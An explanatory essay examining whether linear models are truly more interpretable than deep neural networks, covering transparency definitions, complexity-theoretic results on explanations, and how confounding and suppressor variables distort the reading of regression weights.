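# Are linear models really more interpretable than deep neural networks?

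## The claim and three meanings of transparency

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to a prediction. The common claim is that linear models are interpretable "white boxes" and deep neural networks are "black boxes". A linear model multiplies each input, or feature, by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. Logistic regression, which turns such a sum into a probability, is also a linear model. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, each combining the outputs of the layer before, and may have millions of weights or more.

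Researchers often state this claim as a given. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, wrote that linear and logistic regression clearly meet all three of their standards for transparency. Their summary table marks every kind of multilayer network as failing all three. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, dispute the "white box" label for linear models but agree that it reflects the usual view.

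Researchers still make this claim. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen methods on 216 real datasets and described linear models as the most transparent. They call linear models decomposable because the size and sign of each weight directly indicate what a feature contributes. Their benchmark measured accuracy and training time. They say they did not try to quantify interpretability because there is no accepted metric, so they assumed the transparency ranking rather than measuring it.

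### Two small models written out

Suppose a clinic measures a patient's blood pressure in the left arm (x₁) and in the right arm (x₂). A linear model of these two features has the form

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where ŷ is the prediction, w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a constant. That makes three numbers to learn from data. A small neural network for the same two features, with one layer of two hidden units, has the form

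h₁ = max(0, a₁ + u₁₁x₁ + u₁₂x₂)

h₂ = max(0, a₂ + u₂₁x₁ + u₂₂x₂)

ŷ = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if that sum is negative. Without this cut-off, the three lines would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network would be a linear model. The network with the cut-off has nine numbers to learn. A deep network stacks many such layers.

If we set b = 0 and both weights to 0.5 by hand, the linear model averages the two readings, so it predicts 124 for a patient with 130 on the left and 118 on the right. If we also set the network's parameters by hand, with a₁ = a₂ = c = 0, u₁₁ = u₂₂ = 1, u₁₂ = u₂₁ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1, then the same patient gives h₁ = 12, h₂ = 0 and a prediction of 12. This network computes the gap between the arms, regardless of which is higher. The linear model cannot do this with any choice of b, w₁ and w₂.

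In the linear model, one extra point on the left always adds 0.5 to the prediction. In the network, it adds 1 if the left reading is already higher and subtracts 1 if the right reading is well above it. The effect of the left arm is therefore the same for every patient in the linear model but depends on the patient in the network. Even so, a person can work through either model by hand.

### What "transparent" can mean

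Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people who call a model interpretable often mean different things, and he split transparency into three properties.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Both models above pass this test. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the leeway covers only a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a large model may need only a short calculation for each prediction. A decision tree, for example, may have thousands of branches while any one case passes through ten of them. In a linear model, the calculation grows with the number of features that have non-zero weights, since each of them enters the sum every time. Honegger (2018), in the master's thesis *Shedding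 Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, suggests that an ordinary person could simulate a linear regression with two variables. He does not claim that linear regression always passes the test or that a neural network never does. He offers the threshold of two as an illustration and did not test it in an experiment.

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have a meaning that a person can grasp. People usually read a linear weight as the strength of association between a feature and the outcome, which is meant to give the weight such a meaning. Because the inputs must be meaningful too, Lipton says that models built on anonymous or highly engineered features (quantities computed from the raw measurements) don't qualify. The little network passes only because its hand-picked numbers make h₁ "how far the left arm exceeds the right". Training might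 just as well have produced 0.81 and −1.12 in place of 1 and −1, and then somebody would have to work out what the unit stands for, if anything.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. To train a linear regression is to choose the numbers that make the total squared error over the data as small as possible:

L(b, w₁, w₂) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w₁xᵢ₁ − w₂xᵢ₂)²

As a function of b, w₁ and w₂ this error has the shape of a bowl, so a procedure that keeps going downhill with sensible steps ends at the bottom. Lipton's point is that one can prove this in advance, for datasets nobody has seen yet, and prove too that the solution is unique. Strictly, uniqueness needs a condition: no feature may be an exact linear combination of the others. If the clinic recorded the left-arm pressure twice, in two different units, the bowl would become a trough, and infinitely many sets of weights along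 its floor would give identical predictions. (Ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights, restores a single lowest point.)

Networks have no such guarantee. Swapping the two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, and so does doubling a₁, u₁₁ and u₁₂ while halving v₁. Those duplicates are harmless, but the error surface can also have valleys of different depths, and training may settle in a poor one. Lipton wrote that the training methods for deep networks are powerful in practice, but that nobody could guarantee beforehand that they would work on a new problem.

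A proof about training shows that the procedure found the best weights for the data, but not what those weights mean or whether a person can follow the model's weighted sum.

Later writers have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings, which makes the literature harder to compare than it looks. Billa and colleagues call a model algorithmically transparent when the mathematical route from input to output can be examined, whereas Lipton's definition concerns training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define the properties so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't hold under Lipton's definitions, because a two-unit network with trained weights is easy to simulate, but its units may have no obvious meaning and there is no proof that its training reaches a unique solution.

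Lipton distinguishes all three properties from post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that is produced after training and need not describe how the model calculated it. One common kind, the saliency map, highlights the pixels of an image whose change would most affect the output. It holds only for that image, and shifting a single pixel can produce a very different map. Post-hoc explanations can also be verbal. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model, trained to match human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Those words may be plausible and still misdescribe how the first model chose. Lipton adds that people also explain their decisions readily, even though their brains have none of the three forms of transparency.

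### Where Lipton thinks the claim fails

He accepts the common claim as uncontroversial for algorithmic transparency, but not for simulatability or decomposability. A linear model with enough features is too large for anyone to work through, so a compact network could be more transparent in the sense of simulatability. Decomposability fails when the features are heavily engineered, because the weights then apply to quantities that nobody can picture.

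Linear models can easily reach such sizes. The benchmark by Billa and colleagues covers polynomial regression, a linear model whose features include powers and products of the original inputs. Expanding ten measurements to the third degree produces 285 features. Billa and colleagues classify this method under decomposability, along with the other linear models, though they concede in their discussion that the rapid growth in terms sacrifices transparency.

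But Lipton's comparison is between a large linear model and a small network. If both use the same features, the linear model is always the shorter calculation. With 1,000 features, it has 1,001 parameters, while a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 50 units has 50,101. The network can be the shorter calculation only if it uses far fewer features, for instance because a linear model would need many engineered features to predict as well. So which model is shorter depends largely on whether they are compared using the same features or at the same accuracy.

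Lipton argues that a linear model often needs hand-engineered features to match the accuracy of a deep network, which tends to work on raw or lightly processed inputs. His evidence is a comparison with recurrent networks on clinical data. In the blood-pressure example, a linear model can use the gap between the arms if someone first computes x₃ = |x₁ − x₂| and supplies it as a feature. The computation that the hidden units did then happens during data preparation. Unlike this feature, many engineered features have no plain name.

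From this he concludes that the choice between linear and deep models is often a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. That seems too generous to networks. His definition of decomposability requires meaningful inputs, parameters and calculations, and raw features supply only the inputs. He shows that a linear model can lose decomposability, but showing that a network ever has it would take evidence about what happens inside the network.

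Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not really disagree with him about the facts. They too say that a linear model is simulatable only while it is small, and decomposable only while its variables make sense to the people using it. They even count a single perceptron, a network of one unit, as simulatable. Their table favors linear models because these may drop to a lower level of transparency as they grow, while multilayer networks fail at every level whatever their size.

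### Why linear models are interpretable when they are

The best case for the common claim comes from philosophy. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, starts from models that practitioners already regard as interpretable and asks what makes them so. He considers only the function that a trained model computes, and asks how well a person can grasp what it does across all inputs. Grasping the function requires an ability, such as being able to say how the output would change if an input changed or to predict the model's general behaviour without calculating, and not just a feeling of understanding.

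Räz lists four properties that make linear models graspable in this sense. The function has a simple geometry, since its graph is flat (a line for one feature, a plane for two). Its weights translate directly into behaviour, since each is the strength of its feature's effect on the output. It is additive, so a person can consider the features one at a time and sum their contributions. Finally, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so knowing how the model behaves at one point is enough to know how it behaves at every other. Only linear functions have this last property, and even the small two-unit network lacks it.

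Logistic regression fits the account if we measure a feature's effect in log-odds, because one more unit of the feature always changes the log-odds by its weight. The change in probability depends on the starting point. With a weight of 0.5, one more unit raises a probability of 50% to about 62%, but a probability of 95% only to about 97%.

The fourth property also means that linear models can explain individual cases, because any single prediction can be broken down exactly. For the patient above, 65 from the left arm and 59 from the right make 124. Salih and Wang argue that linear models cannot explain individual cases, such as why a bank turned down a particular mortgage application, because a weight is an average over the whole training set. The weight does come from the whole set, but the model applies it identically to everyone, so the breakdown is exact for each person.

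Räz answers Lipton's point about size by arguing that every kind of model gets harder to understand as inputs are added, and that interpretability comes in degrees. This reply is persuasive, though limited. Nobody can simulate a linear model with 1,000 features in their head, but anyone can read off how one more unit of a given feature would change the prediction. Nothing comparable can be seen at a glance in a network of that size.

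Räz sets the other objections aside. He agrees that it is a real problem that weights depend on which features someone selected and how they processed them, but he thinks it concerns the relation between the model and the world. He says the same about engineered features, where his reply is weaker. If nobody can say what feature 412 is, a person can recite how one more unit of it changes the function's output without understanding much, and this problem arises before any question about the world. Lipton's decomposability handles engineered features better because, unlike Räz's account, it does not take the features as given.

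### Reading the model and reading the world

These replies reflect Räz's distinction between understanding a model, which means knowing what it computes, and understanding something with the model, which means using its weights to learn about the patients, borrowers or hotels that the data came from.

A reader can understand a linear model perfectly and still draw a false conclusion about what it models, as an example from Salih and Wang shows. Hotel bookings in a European tourist city rise with the temperature up to a point in midsummer and then fall. A linear model has to describe this with a single weight, which will be close to zero if the rise and the fall roughly balance. A reader who sees that weight would be right to say that temperature makes almost no difference to the model's predictions, but wrong to conclude that tourists do not care about the weather.

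Philosophers disagree about how much the second kind of understanding depends on the first. According to Räz, Emily Sullivan has argued that people already understand machine-learning models well enough to learn about the world with them. Räz and Claus Beisbart reject this view. Räz holds that one has to know what a model predicts before one can ask why its predictions match reality when they do.

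The distinction clarifies what some of the best-known objections to linear models are about. Lipton warns, for example, that the weight on flu vaccination can change sign depending on which other features the model includes. With either sign, a person can read the model equally well and work through it equally fast. The problem arises when they take either sign as a fact about vaccines.

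## What mathematics says about following a model's calculation

Lipton suggests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. A linear model of text, like a decision tree, can be large but need little work for one prediction.

### Counting parameters and operations

A linear spam filter with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has a weight for each word, plus a constant. Each word is a feature, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. If a message contains 100 of these words, the other 49,900 features are zero and add nothing to the sum. A person can then check the result by looking up 100 weights, adding them to the constant and seeing whether the total is positive. This is tedious but feasible. It isn't feasible to take in the whole filter, because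 its weights would fill a 500-page book at 100 to the page.

Adding a third hidden unit to the blood-pressure network of the previous section increases its parameters from nine to 13. A prediction then takes nine multiplications, nine additions and three cut-offs at zero. By either measure, this network is easier to simulate than the spam filter.

So the type of model does not determine whether a person can follow the calculation, and Lipton makes the same point about rule lists. But the example proves little else, since nobody could filter spam with 13 parameters and two inputs. With the filter's 50,000 inputs, a network with even three hidden units would require about 300 additions in the first layer alone for the same message. Networks used in practice are usually far larger. At one operation per second, a person would need about 23 days without a break to work through a fully connected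 network with a million weights, each requiring a multiplication and an addition.

These counts also treat every step as equally hard, and only experiments with people can show how well they predict human mistakes.

### Three questions about one prediction

Working through a model's calculation gives its output for one input, but a person who has been refused a loan usually wants to know what would have changed the decision, which depends on the model's outputs for other inputs. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the computation needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the problem. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this theory to test the folk claim that "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks". Under its definition, one class of models is more interpretable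 than another for a given question if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first than for the second.

This is a different test from simulatability. Computing either kind of model's output is easy by the theory's standards, because the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Every difference below comes from questions about inputs the model did not receive.

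Barceló and colleagues restrict themselves to yes/no features and yes/no outputs. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The editor might say that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough. Or the editor might say that the software rejects anything over 10 pages in type smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains, or that it accepts only one in 20 of the papers that never cite the journal. Each reply answers a question with an exact definition:

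- **Smallest change.** Given an input and a number k, is there another input that differs from it in at most k features and gets the opposite output?
- **Smallest sufficient set.** Is there a set of at most k features such that every input with the same values on that set gets the same output?
- **Counting completions.** Given values for some features and blanks for the rest, how many ways of filling the blanks lead to a yes? Dividing by the number of ways gives the probability of a yes if a fair coin decides each blank.

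One of their examples has the weights 3, −5 and −2 and the input (1, 0, 1). Suppose a lender uses these weights and approves a loan when the weighted sum is zero or more.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Drop in the sum if the value flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a steady job | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Has missed a payment | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Has another loan | −2 | 1 | −2 (the sum rises) |

The applicant's sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is yes. To find the smallest change, we flip the feature with the largest drop first. A missed payment takes the sum to −4, so one change is enough. (Losing the job would also do it.)

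To find the smallest sufficient set, we hold features at their current values in the same order and assume the worst values for the others. If we hold only the clean payment record, the worst case is an applicant with no job and another loan, whose sum is −2. If we also hold the job, the lowest possible sum is 1. These two features together therefore guarantee approval, and no single feature does.

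Counting completions means listing them. If the payment record is clean and the other two features are blank, there are four possible applicants, and the lender approves three of them.

### How hard the questions are

The shortcut of ranking the features once works for a weighted sum because each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. In the two-unit blood-pressure network, if the two arms' readings start equal, raising either one widens the gap between them, but raising both equally does not change it. A ranking based on changing one reading at a time would not show this.

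Barceló and colleagues proved how much the difference matters. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). For a coNP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample is quick to check. Theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than either, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

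| Question about one prediction | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking whether a given set is sufficient | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The proof for the smallest change shows why the problem is hard. A hidden unit can compute logical operations. For instance, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 only if both inputs are 1. Networks can therefore represent any logical formula, including one for a puzzle known as vertex cover. The puzzle is to find the fewest junctions in a map of corridors where guards can be posted so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. Barceló and colleagues construct a network with one feature per junction, whose output is yes exactly when the guards cover every corridor.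 Starting from no guards, the smallest change that produces a yes is the solution to the puzzle. A fast method for finding the smallest change in any network would therefore solve vertex cover quickly, which nobody has found a way to do in decades of trying.

Counting is hard even for linear classifiers because ranking the features does not help. Fifty blanks leave about 10¹⁵ combinations, and counting those that stay below a threshold is a version of the knapsack problem, like counting the sets of objects that fit within a weight limit. Counting is still easier for linear classifiers than for networks in two ways that the table does not show. If a linear classifier's weights are small whole numbers, a computer can tally how many combinations reach each total. Barceló and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time method can closely approximate the count for any linear classifier. Under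 standard assumptions, neither shortcut exists for networks.

*Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding the largest change to an input that leaves the output the same is also easier for linear classifiers than for multilayer networks.

Finding a change that is merely close to the best is also hard in the worst case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) scores each change by its size plus the squared error between the resulting output and the desired one. It proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and yes/no inputs, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a score within even an exponential factor of the best unless P = NP.

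Their survey of earlier results also shows that linear classifiers lose their advantage when several are combined into an ensemble. Finding the smallest change then becomes NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient set Σ₂ᵖ-complete, just as for networks. This is not very surprising, since a vote among linear classifiers is in effect a network with one hidden layer.

None of these results distinguishes deep networks from shallow ones, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues did find a difference using a finer theory that treats k as a small number. For networks whose weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six, if a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

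### One prediction or the whole model

The results so far concern one prediction at a time. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) asked about the whole model, including which features are enough to determine the output for every possible input. Here linear classifiers mostly lose their advantage. For both linear classifiers and multilayer networks, it is coNP-complete to find the smallest such set of features, to check whether a given set is enough, or to check whether a feature is redundant, meaning that it can never change the output. Only one of the paper's five whole-model questions remained easier for linear classifiers: whether changing a given feature flips the output for every input.

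Checking whether a feature is redundant is hard. Suppose a model has three yes/no features with weights 10, 10 and 1, and outputs yes when the sum reaches 10. Without the third feature the sum is 0, 10 or 20, and adding 1 never changes the output, so the third feature is redundant despite its weight. To establish that, we need to know which totals the other weights can reach. With many features this becomes the subset-sum problem, on which Bassan and colleagues base their proof.

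Räz is still right that a weight describes its feature's effect on the sum for every input. But the feature's effect on a yes/no decision depends on how close the other features bring the sum to the threshold.

For neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is easier for the whole model, where it is coNP-complete, than for a single prediction, where it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A single prediction can have exponentially many sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed, while the whole model has only one, which contains every feature that can change some prediction.

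Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, extended the analysis to generalized additive models, which have the form

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ)

where each fᵢ is a curve that depends on one feature. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. If each feature takes values from a short fixed list, the smallest change and the smallest sufficient set take polynomial time even when a separate neural network computes each curve. A computer can tabulate the curves and then compare their contributions much as it would for a linear model. So the straight lines are not what makes these questions easy; the addition is.

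When features are continuous, their values can't all be listed in a table. The two questions then become hard for sums of neural networks but stay easy for sums of smooth curves. Checking for redundancy also becomes easy for smooth curves, so puzzles like the one with weights 10, 10 and 1 depend on discrete inputs. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the features, can be computed in polynomial time for smooth additive models that output a number, but computing them is #P-complete for those that apply a threshold to output a yes or no.

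Questions about a whole model also get easier when they concern only a collected dataset. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) take a row of the dataset, draw another row that matches it on a chosen set of features, and measure how often the model gives both the same output. Averaged over all rows, this probability never falls when features are added to the set, although it can fall for a single row. An algorithm can therefore start with every feature and remove them one at a time, as long as the average stays above a threshold such as 95%. This takes polynomial time for any model, including neural networks, whereas the corresponding task for a single prediction is NP-hard for neural networks. No further feature can be removed from the resulting set without breaching the threshold, but a different set may be smaller.

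### Beyond the worst case

A hardness proof needs only one family of networks that are hard to analyze, such as those built from corridor maps, so it does not show that a network trained on loan records is hard to analyze. Artelt and colleagues note that heuristics, which come without guarantees, often find useful changes, and they call for more research on average cases. They also point out that most of the proofs assume categorical features, which leaves continuous ones largely unexplored. Complexity classes describe how computation grows with problem size, so they matter little for small models. A network with 20 yes/no inputs has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

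Polynomial time is a standard for computers, however. A person would need days to rank the spam filter's 50,000 words. The answer can also be too long to use. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) describe a linear classifier with 1,000 yes/no features and a threshold of 1,250. One feature has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. If every feature is 1, the smallest set that guarantees the output contains 251 features, the heavy one and any 250 others. Citing the psychologist George Miller, they suggest that people struggle with explanations of more than nine features.

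Yet the heavy feature alone makes the output at least 99.9999% certain if each of the others is set by a fair coin flip. Finding the smallest set of features that gives a chosen probability is intractable even for linear classifiers, because it involves counting. Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method for linear classifiers that allows a small error in the probability, so an explanation might hold for 94.9997% of cases instead of 95%. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for decision trees or neural networks. This is perhaps the best mathematical support for the common claim that linear models are more interpretable, since it concerns explanations short enough to read.

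This depends on choosing features by coin flip, though, and real applicants are not random combinations of features. The smallest change may describe someone who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. One remedy is to screen out unrealistic inputs with a neural network, but the difficulty then lies in deciding which inputs are realistic. According to a survey by Artelt and colleagues, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that, with this screening, finding the smallest change or the smallest sufficient set is as hard for a linear classifier as for a network.

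Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to human readers. Their proofs also do not require the features to mean anything. If the lender's features were "component 4", "component 17" and "component 212", a computer would find the smallest change in the same number of steps, but the applicant could do nothing with the answer.

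## Why a weight depends on the other features in the model

A feature's weight in a linear model is the difference in prediction between two cases that differ by one unit in that feature and agree on every other feature in the model. Adding or removing another feature therefore changes the comparison that the weight describes, and the weight can grow, shrink or change sign. In Lipton's example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features such as old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

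### The omitted-variable formula

For least-squares regression, the size of the change follows from a short calculation. Suppose the full model has two features:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + e

Here y is the true outcome and e is the error left over for each case. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with both features. If they were correlated with either feature, adjusting that feature's weight would reduce the total squared error.

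Now suppose someone leaves out x₂. The effect on the weight of x₁ depends on how closely x₂ follows x₁, which we can measure by fitting a line that predicts x₂ from x₁:

x₂ = c + dx₁ + u

The slope d is the average rise in x₂ for each extra unit of x₁, and u is the part of x₂ that is uncorrelated with x₁. Substituting this line into the full model gives:

y = (b + w₂c) + (w₁ + w₂d)x₁ + (w₂u + e)

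Neither u nor e is correlated with x₁, so this is the least-squares fit for x₁ alone. Its weight is w₁ + w₂d, or in words:

short weight = full weight + (weight of the omitted feature × its slope on the included one)

The weight of x₁ thus absorbs whatever part of x₂'s contribution x₁ can predict. It stays the same only if x₂ has a weight of zero in the full model or if the two features are uncorrelated. This is a fact of algebra and holds in any dataset, however large. (Strongly correlated features also make weights unstable from one sample to the next, which is a separate problem.)

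The formula does not hold exactly for logistic regression, where omitting a feature can change the weight of an included one even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 50% in severe cases and from 50% to 80% in mild ones, which multiplies the odds by four in both groups. Suppose also that severity is uncorrelated with treatment, with severe cases making up half of both the treated and the untreated patients. The drug then raises the overall recovery rate from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only about 3.4, so a model without severity would give the drug a smaller weight.

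### A vaccine that seems to cause flu

Lipton gives no figures for his flu example, so these are invented. Half of 2,000 people are at high risk of flu. In that half, 80% have been vaccinated, compared with 20% in the low-risk half. Vaccination lowers the risk of flu by five percentage points in both halves.

| Group | Flu cases without vaccine | Flu cases with vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
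| Low risk | 48 of 800 (6%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Everyone | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) | 122 of 1,000 (12.2%) |

A linear model whose only feature is vaccination has to reproduce the bottom row, so the weight on vaccination is +3.4 points. Adding a feature for being at high risk changes that weight to −5 points. The model's prediction in percent is then 6 − 5 × (vaccinated) + 14 × (high risk), which matches all four groups exactly.

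The omitted feature, high risk, has a weight of 14. Its slope on vaccination is 0.6, because 80% of vaccinated people are at high risk compared with 20% of the unvaccinated. The formula therefore gives vaccination a short weight of −5 + 14 × 0.6 = 3.4. If the model leaves out vaccination instead, the weight on high risk changes from 14 to 14 − 5 × 0.6 = 11. If half of each risk group had been vaccinated, the slope would be zero and the weight on vaccination would be −5 with or without the other feature.

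Neither model contains a mistake. A clinic that knows only people's vaccination records and wants to predict how many of them will get flu should use the weight of +3.4. Someone deciding whether to get the vaccine should use −5, if the two groups capture every relevant difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

A neural network given only the vaccination record would have the same problem, because its best predictions would also be 8.8% and 12.2%. So the example gives no reason to prefer networks.

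### Confounding in real vaccine research

In actual studies of flu vaccines, the missing feature is often general health, and it can bias the result in the other direction. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) analysed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years. During flu seasons, vaccinated people's risk of death was 0.56 times that of unvaccinated people, which looks like strong protection.

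Jackson and colleagues then looked at the months when a flu vaccine should do little. The ratio was 0.39 before the flu season and 0.74 after it. The vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths before the flu arrives, so they concluded that healthier seniors were more likely to get vaccinated. This bias was large enough to account for the whole association during the season. The vaccine may still have saved lives, but the comparison could not show whether it did.

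When Jackson and colleagues adjusted for diagnoses in the medical records, the vaccine appeared even more protective in all three periods, including the one before the season. By the omitted-variable formula, this probably means that vaccinated people had more of the recorded illnesses that raise risk, even though they were healthier in ways that the records missed. Adjusting for those illnesses removed one bias that had been partly hiding another. Adding features therefore does not necessarily bring a weight closer to the effect that a reader has in mind.

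Better-chosen features can change a weight substantially. HealthDay reported on a study by Dean Eurich and colleagues at the University of Alberta of 704 older patients hospitalized with pneumonia outside the flu season. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the odds of death for vaccinated patients were 0.45 times those for unvaccinated patients. When the researchers also adjusted for how well patients could function and for their socioeconomic status, the ratio was 0.81 and no longer statistically significant. In a logistic regression, the weight on vaccination would change from about −0.80 to −0.21.

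A reader could not have told from the first of those regressions alone that its weight was misleading. In both studies, the researchers found the problem because they knew from outside the model that a flu vaccine should not save many lives when there is little flu.

### Reading every weight as an effect

Even when one weight measures an effect, the other weights in the model may not. Medical papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list the results of a regression in Table 2, with a row for each feature. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) argues that this layout encourages readers to interpret all the rows in the same way.

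Their example is a study of how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke over ten years. They assume that age influences smoking, HIV infection and stroke, and that smoking influences HIV infection and stroke. The analysts fit this model:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

Under these assumptions, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke. But β₂ is only part of the effect of smoking, because the model holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. β₃ leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV. All three weights are correct, but a reader who compares them as if they were all total effects will understate or overstate the role of smoking and age.

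Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. Suppose this is stress. The HIV weight is still correct, since adjusting for smoking and age blocks every route by which stress could distort it, but the smoking weight is now wrong because smokers are more stressed.

The age weight is wrong too. If older people smoke more, a young person who smokes a pack a day is more likely than an older one to have another reason to smoke, such as stress. So when we compare old and young people who smoke equally, the young ones also tend to be more stressed. Adjusting for smoking creates this bias, but leaving smoking out would bias the HIV weight.

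One solution is to fit a separate model for each question. If there is no unmeasured cause, estimating the total effect of smoking requires a model without HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires a model with age alone. Westreich and Greenland also suggest reporting only the main effect in the table and listing the other features in a footnote. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, an analysis of nearly three million births in California, describes the practice they warned against as still common.

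A weight's meaning can also change when analysts add a feature computed from existing ones. If the effect of HIV varies with age, they may add the product of HIV and age. Then β₁, the weight on HIV, becomes the effect of HIV at age zero, which is irrelevant in a study of adults. Westreich and Greenland subtract 40 from age so that β₁ is the effect in 40-year-olds.

They also worry that the desire for a simple table leads researchers to choose models that are too simple. Flexible curves and "black-box" machine learning can fit the data better, though their parameters are hard to interpret. Researchers can still compare what such a model predicts for, say, people who smoke a pack a day and non-smokers. This takes more work than copying out a weight, but the comparison has a clear meaning and does not require a linear model.

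In the HIV study, β₁ has a causal interpretation because the analysts chose the other features for that purpose. People who build predictive models usually choose features to improve accuracy, so they have no reason to expect any of the weights to be a causal effect.

### Features that only cancel noise

In the flu example, vaccination is associated with flu even in the model that omits risk. A feature with no association with the outcome can also have a large weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

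Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal s together with noise n, such as the patient's heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the noise:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The task is to predict the brain signal s. The exact solution is ŷ = x₁ − x₂, with weights 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size even though x₂ contains none of the brain signal, so a reader comparing them by size might wrongly conclude that both sensors detect it.

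The omitted-variable formula gives the same result. Because x₁ rises by one unit for each unit of noise, leaving out x₁ changes the weight of x₂ to −1 + 1 × 1 = 0, so the second sensor is useless alone. If we leave out x₂ instead, and the signal and the noise both have a variance of 1, the weight of x₁ falls to ½. The prediction, which is perfect with both sensors, then misses half of the signal's variance.

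Such features could easily occur in medicine. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, for a disease that affects both equally often. Suppose the disease raises the marker by 10 units and men have readings 5 units higher than women (these numbers are invented). A linear model can then identify the disease exactly by computing 0.1 × marker − 0.5 × male, ignoring a constant. A doctor who sees the −0.5 might think that being male protects against the disease, but the −0.5 only corrects for men's higher readings.

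A suppressor's weight can be positive, and it can be larger than the weight of the feature it corrects. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two conditions differ in their average on one channel but not on the other. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. Combining the channels this way raises the correlation with the true condition from 0.83, for the informative channel alone, to 0.92.

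### Haufe's transformation

Haufe and colleagues worried about using such weights to locate brain functions. In their most extreme scenario, a surgeon decides where to cut by looking at a classifier's weights, and so removes healthy tissue or misses the right place. They argue that the surgeon needs to know how strongly the signal appears in each measurement, but the weights only specify how to compute the signal from the measurements.

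To remedy this, they multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which contains each feature's variance and its covariance with every other feature. For a model with one output, the product is the covariance between each feature and the output. Dividing it by the variance of the output gives the strength of the signal in each feature.

In the two-sensor example with unit variances, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The output also has a variance of 1, so the division changes nothing:

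strength in x₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

strength in x₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

These values describe the sensors correctly. The original weights are sure to be proportional to the transformed ones, whatever the target, only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

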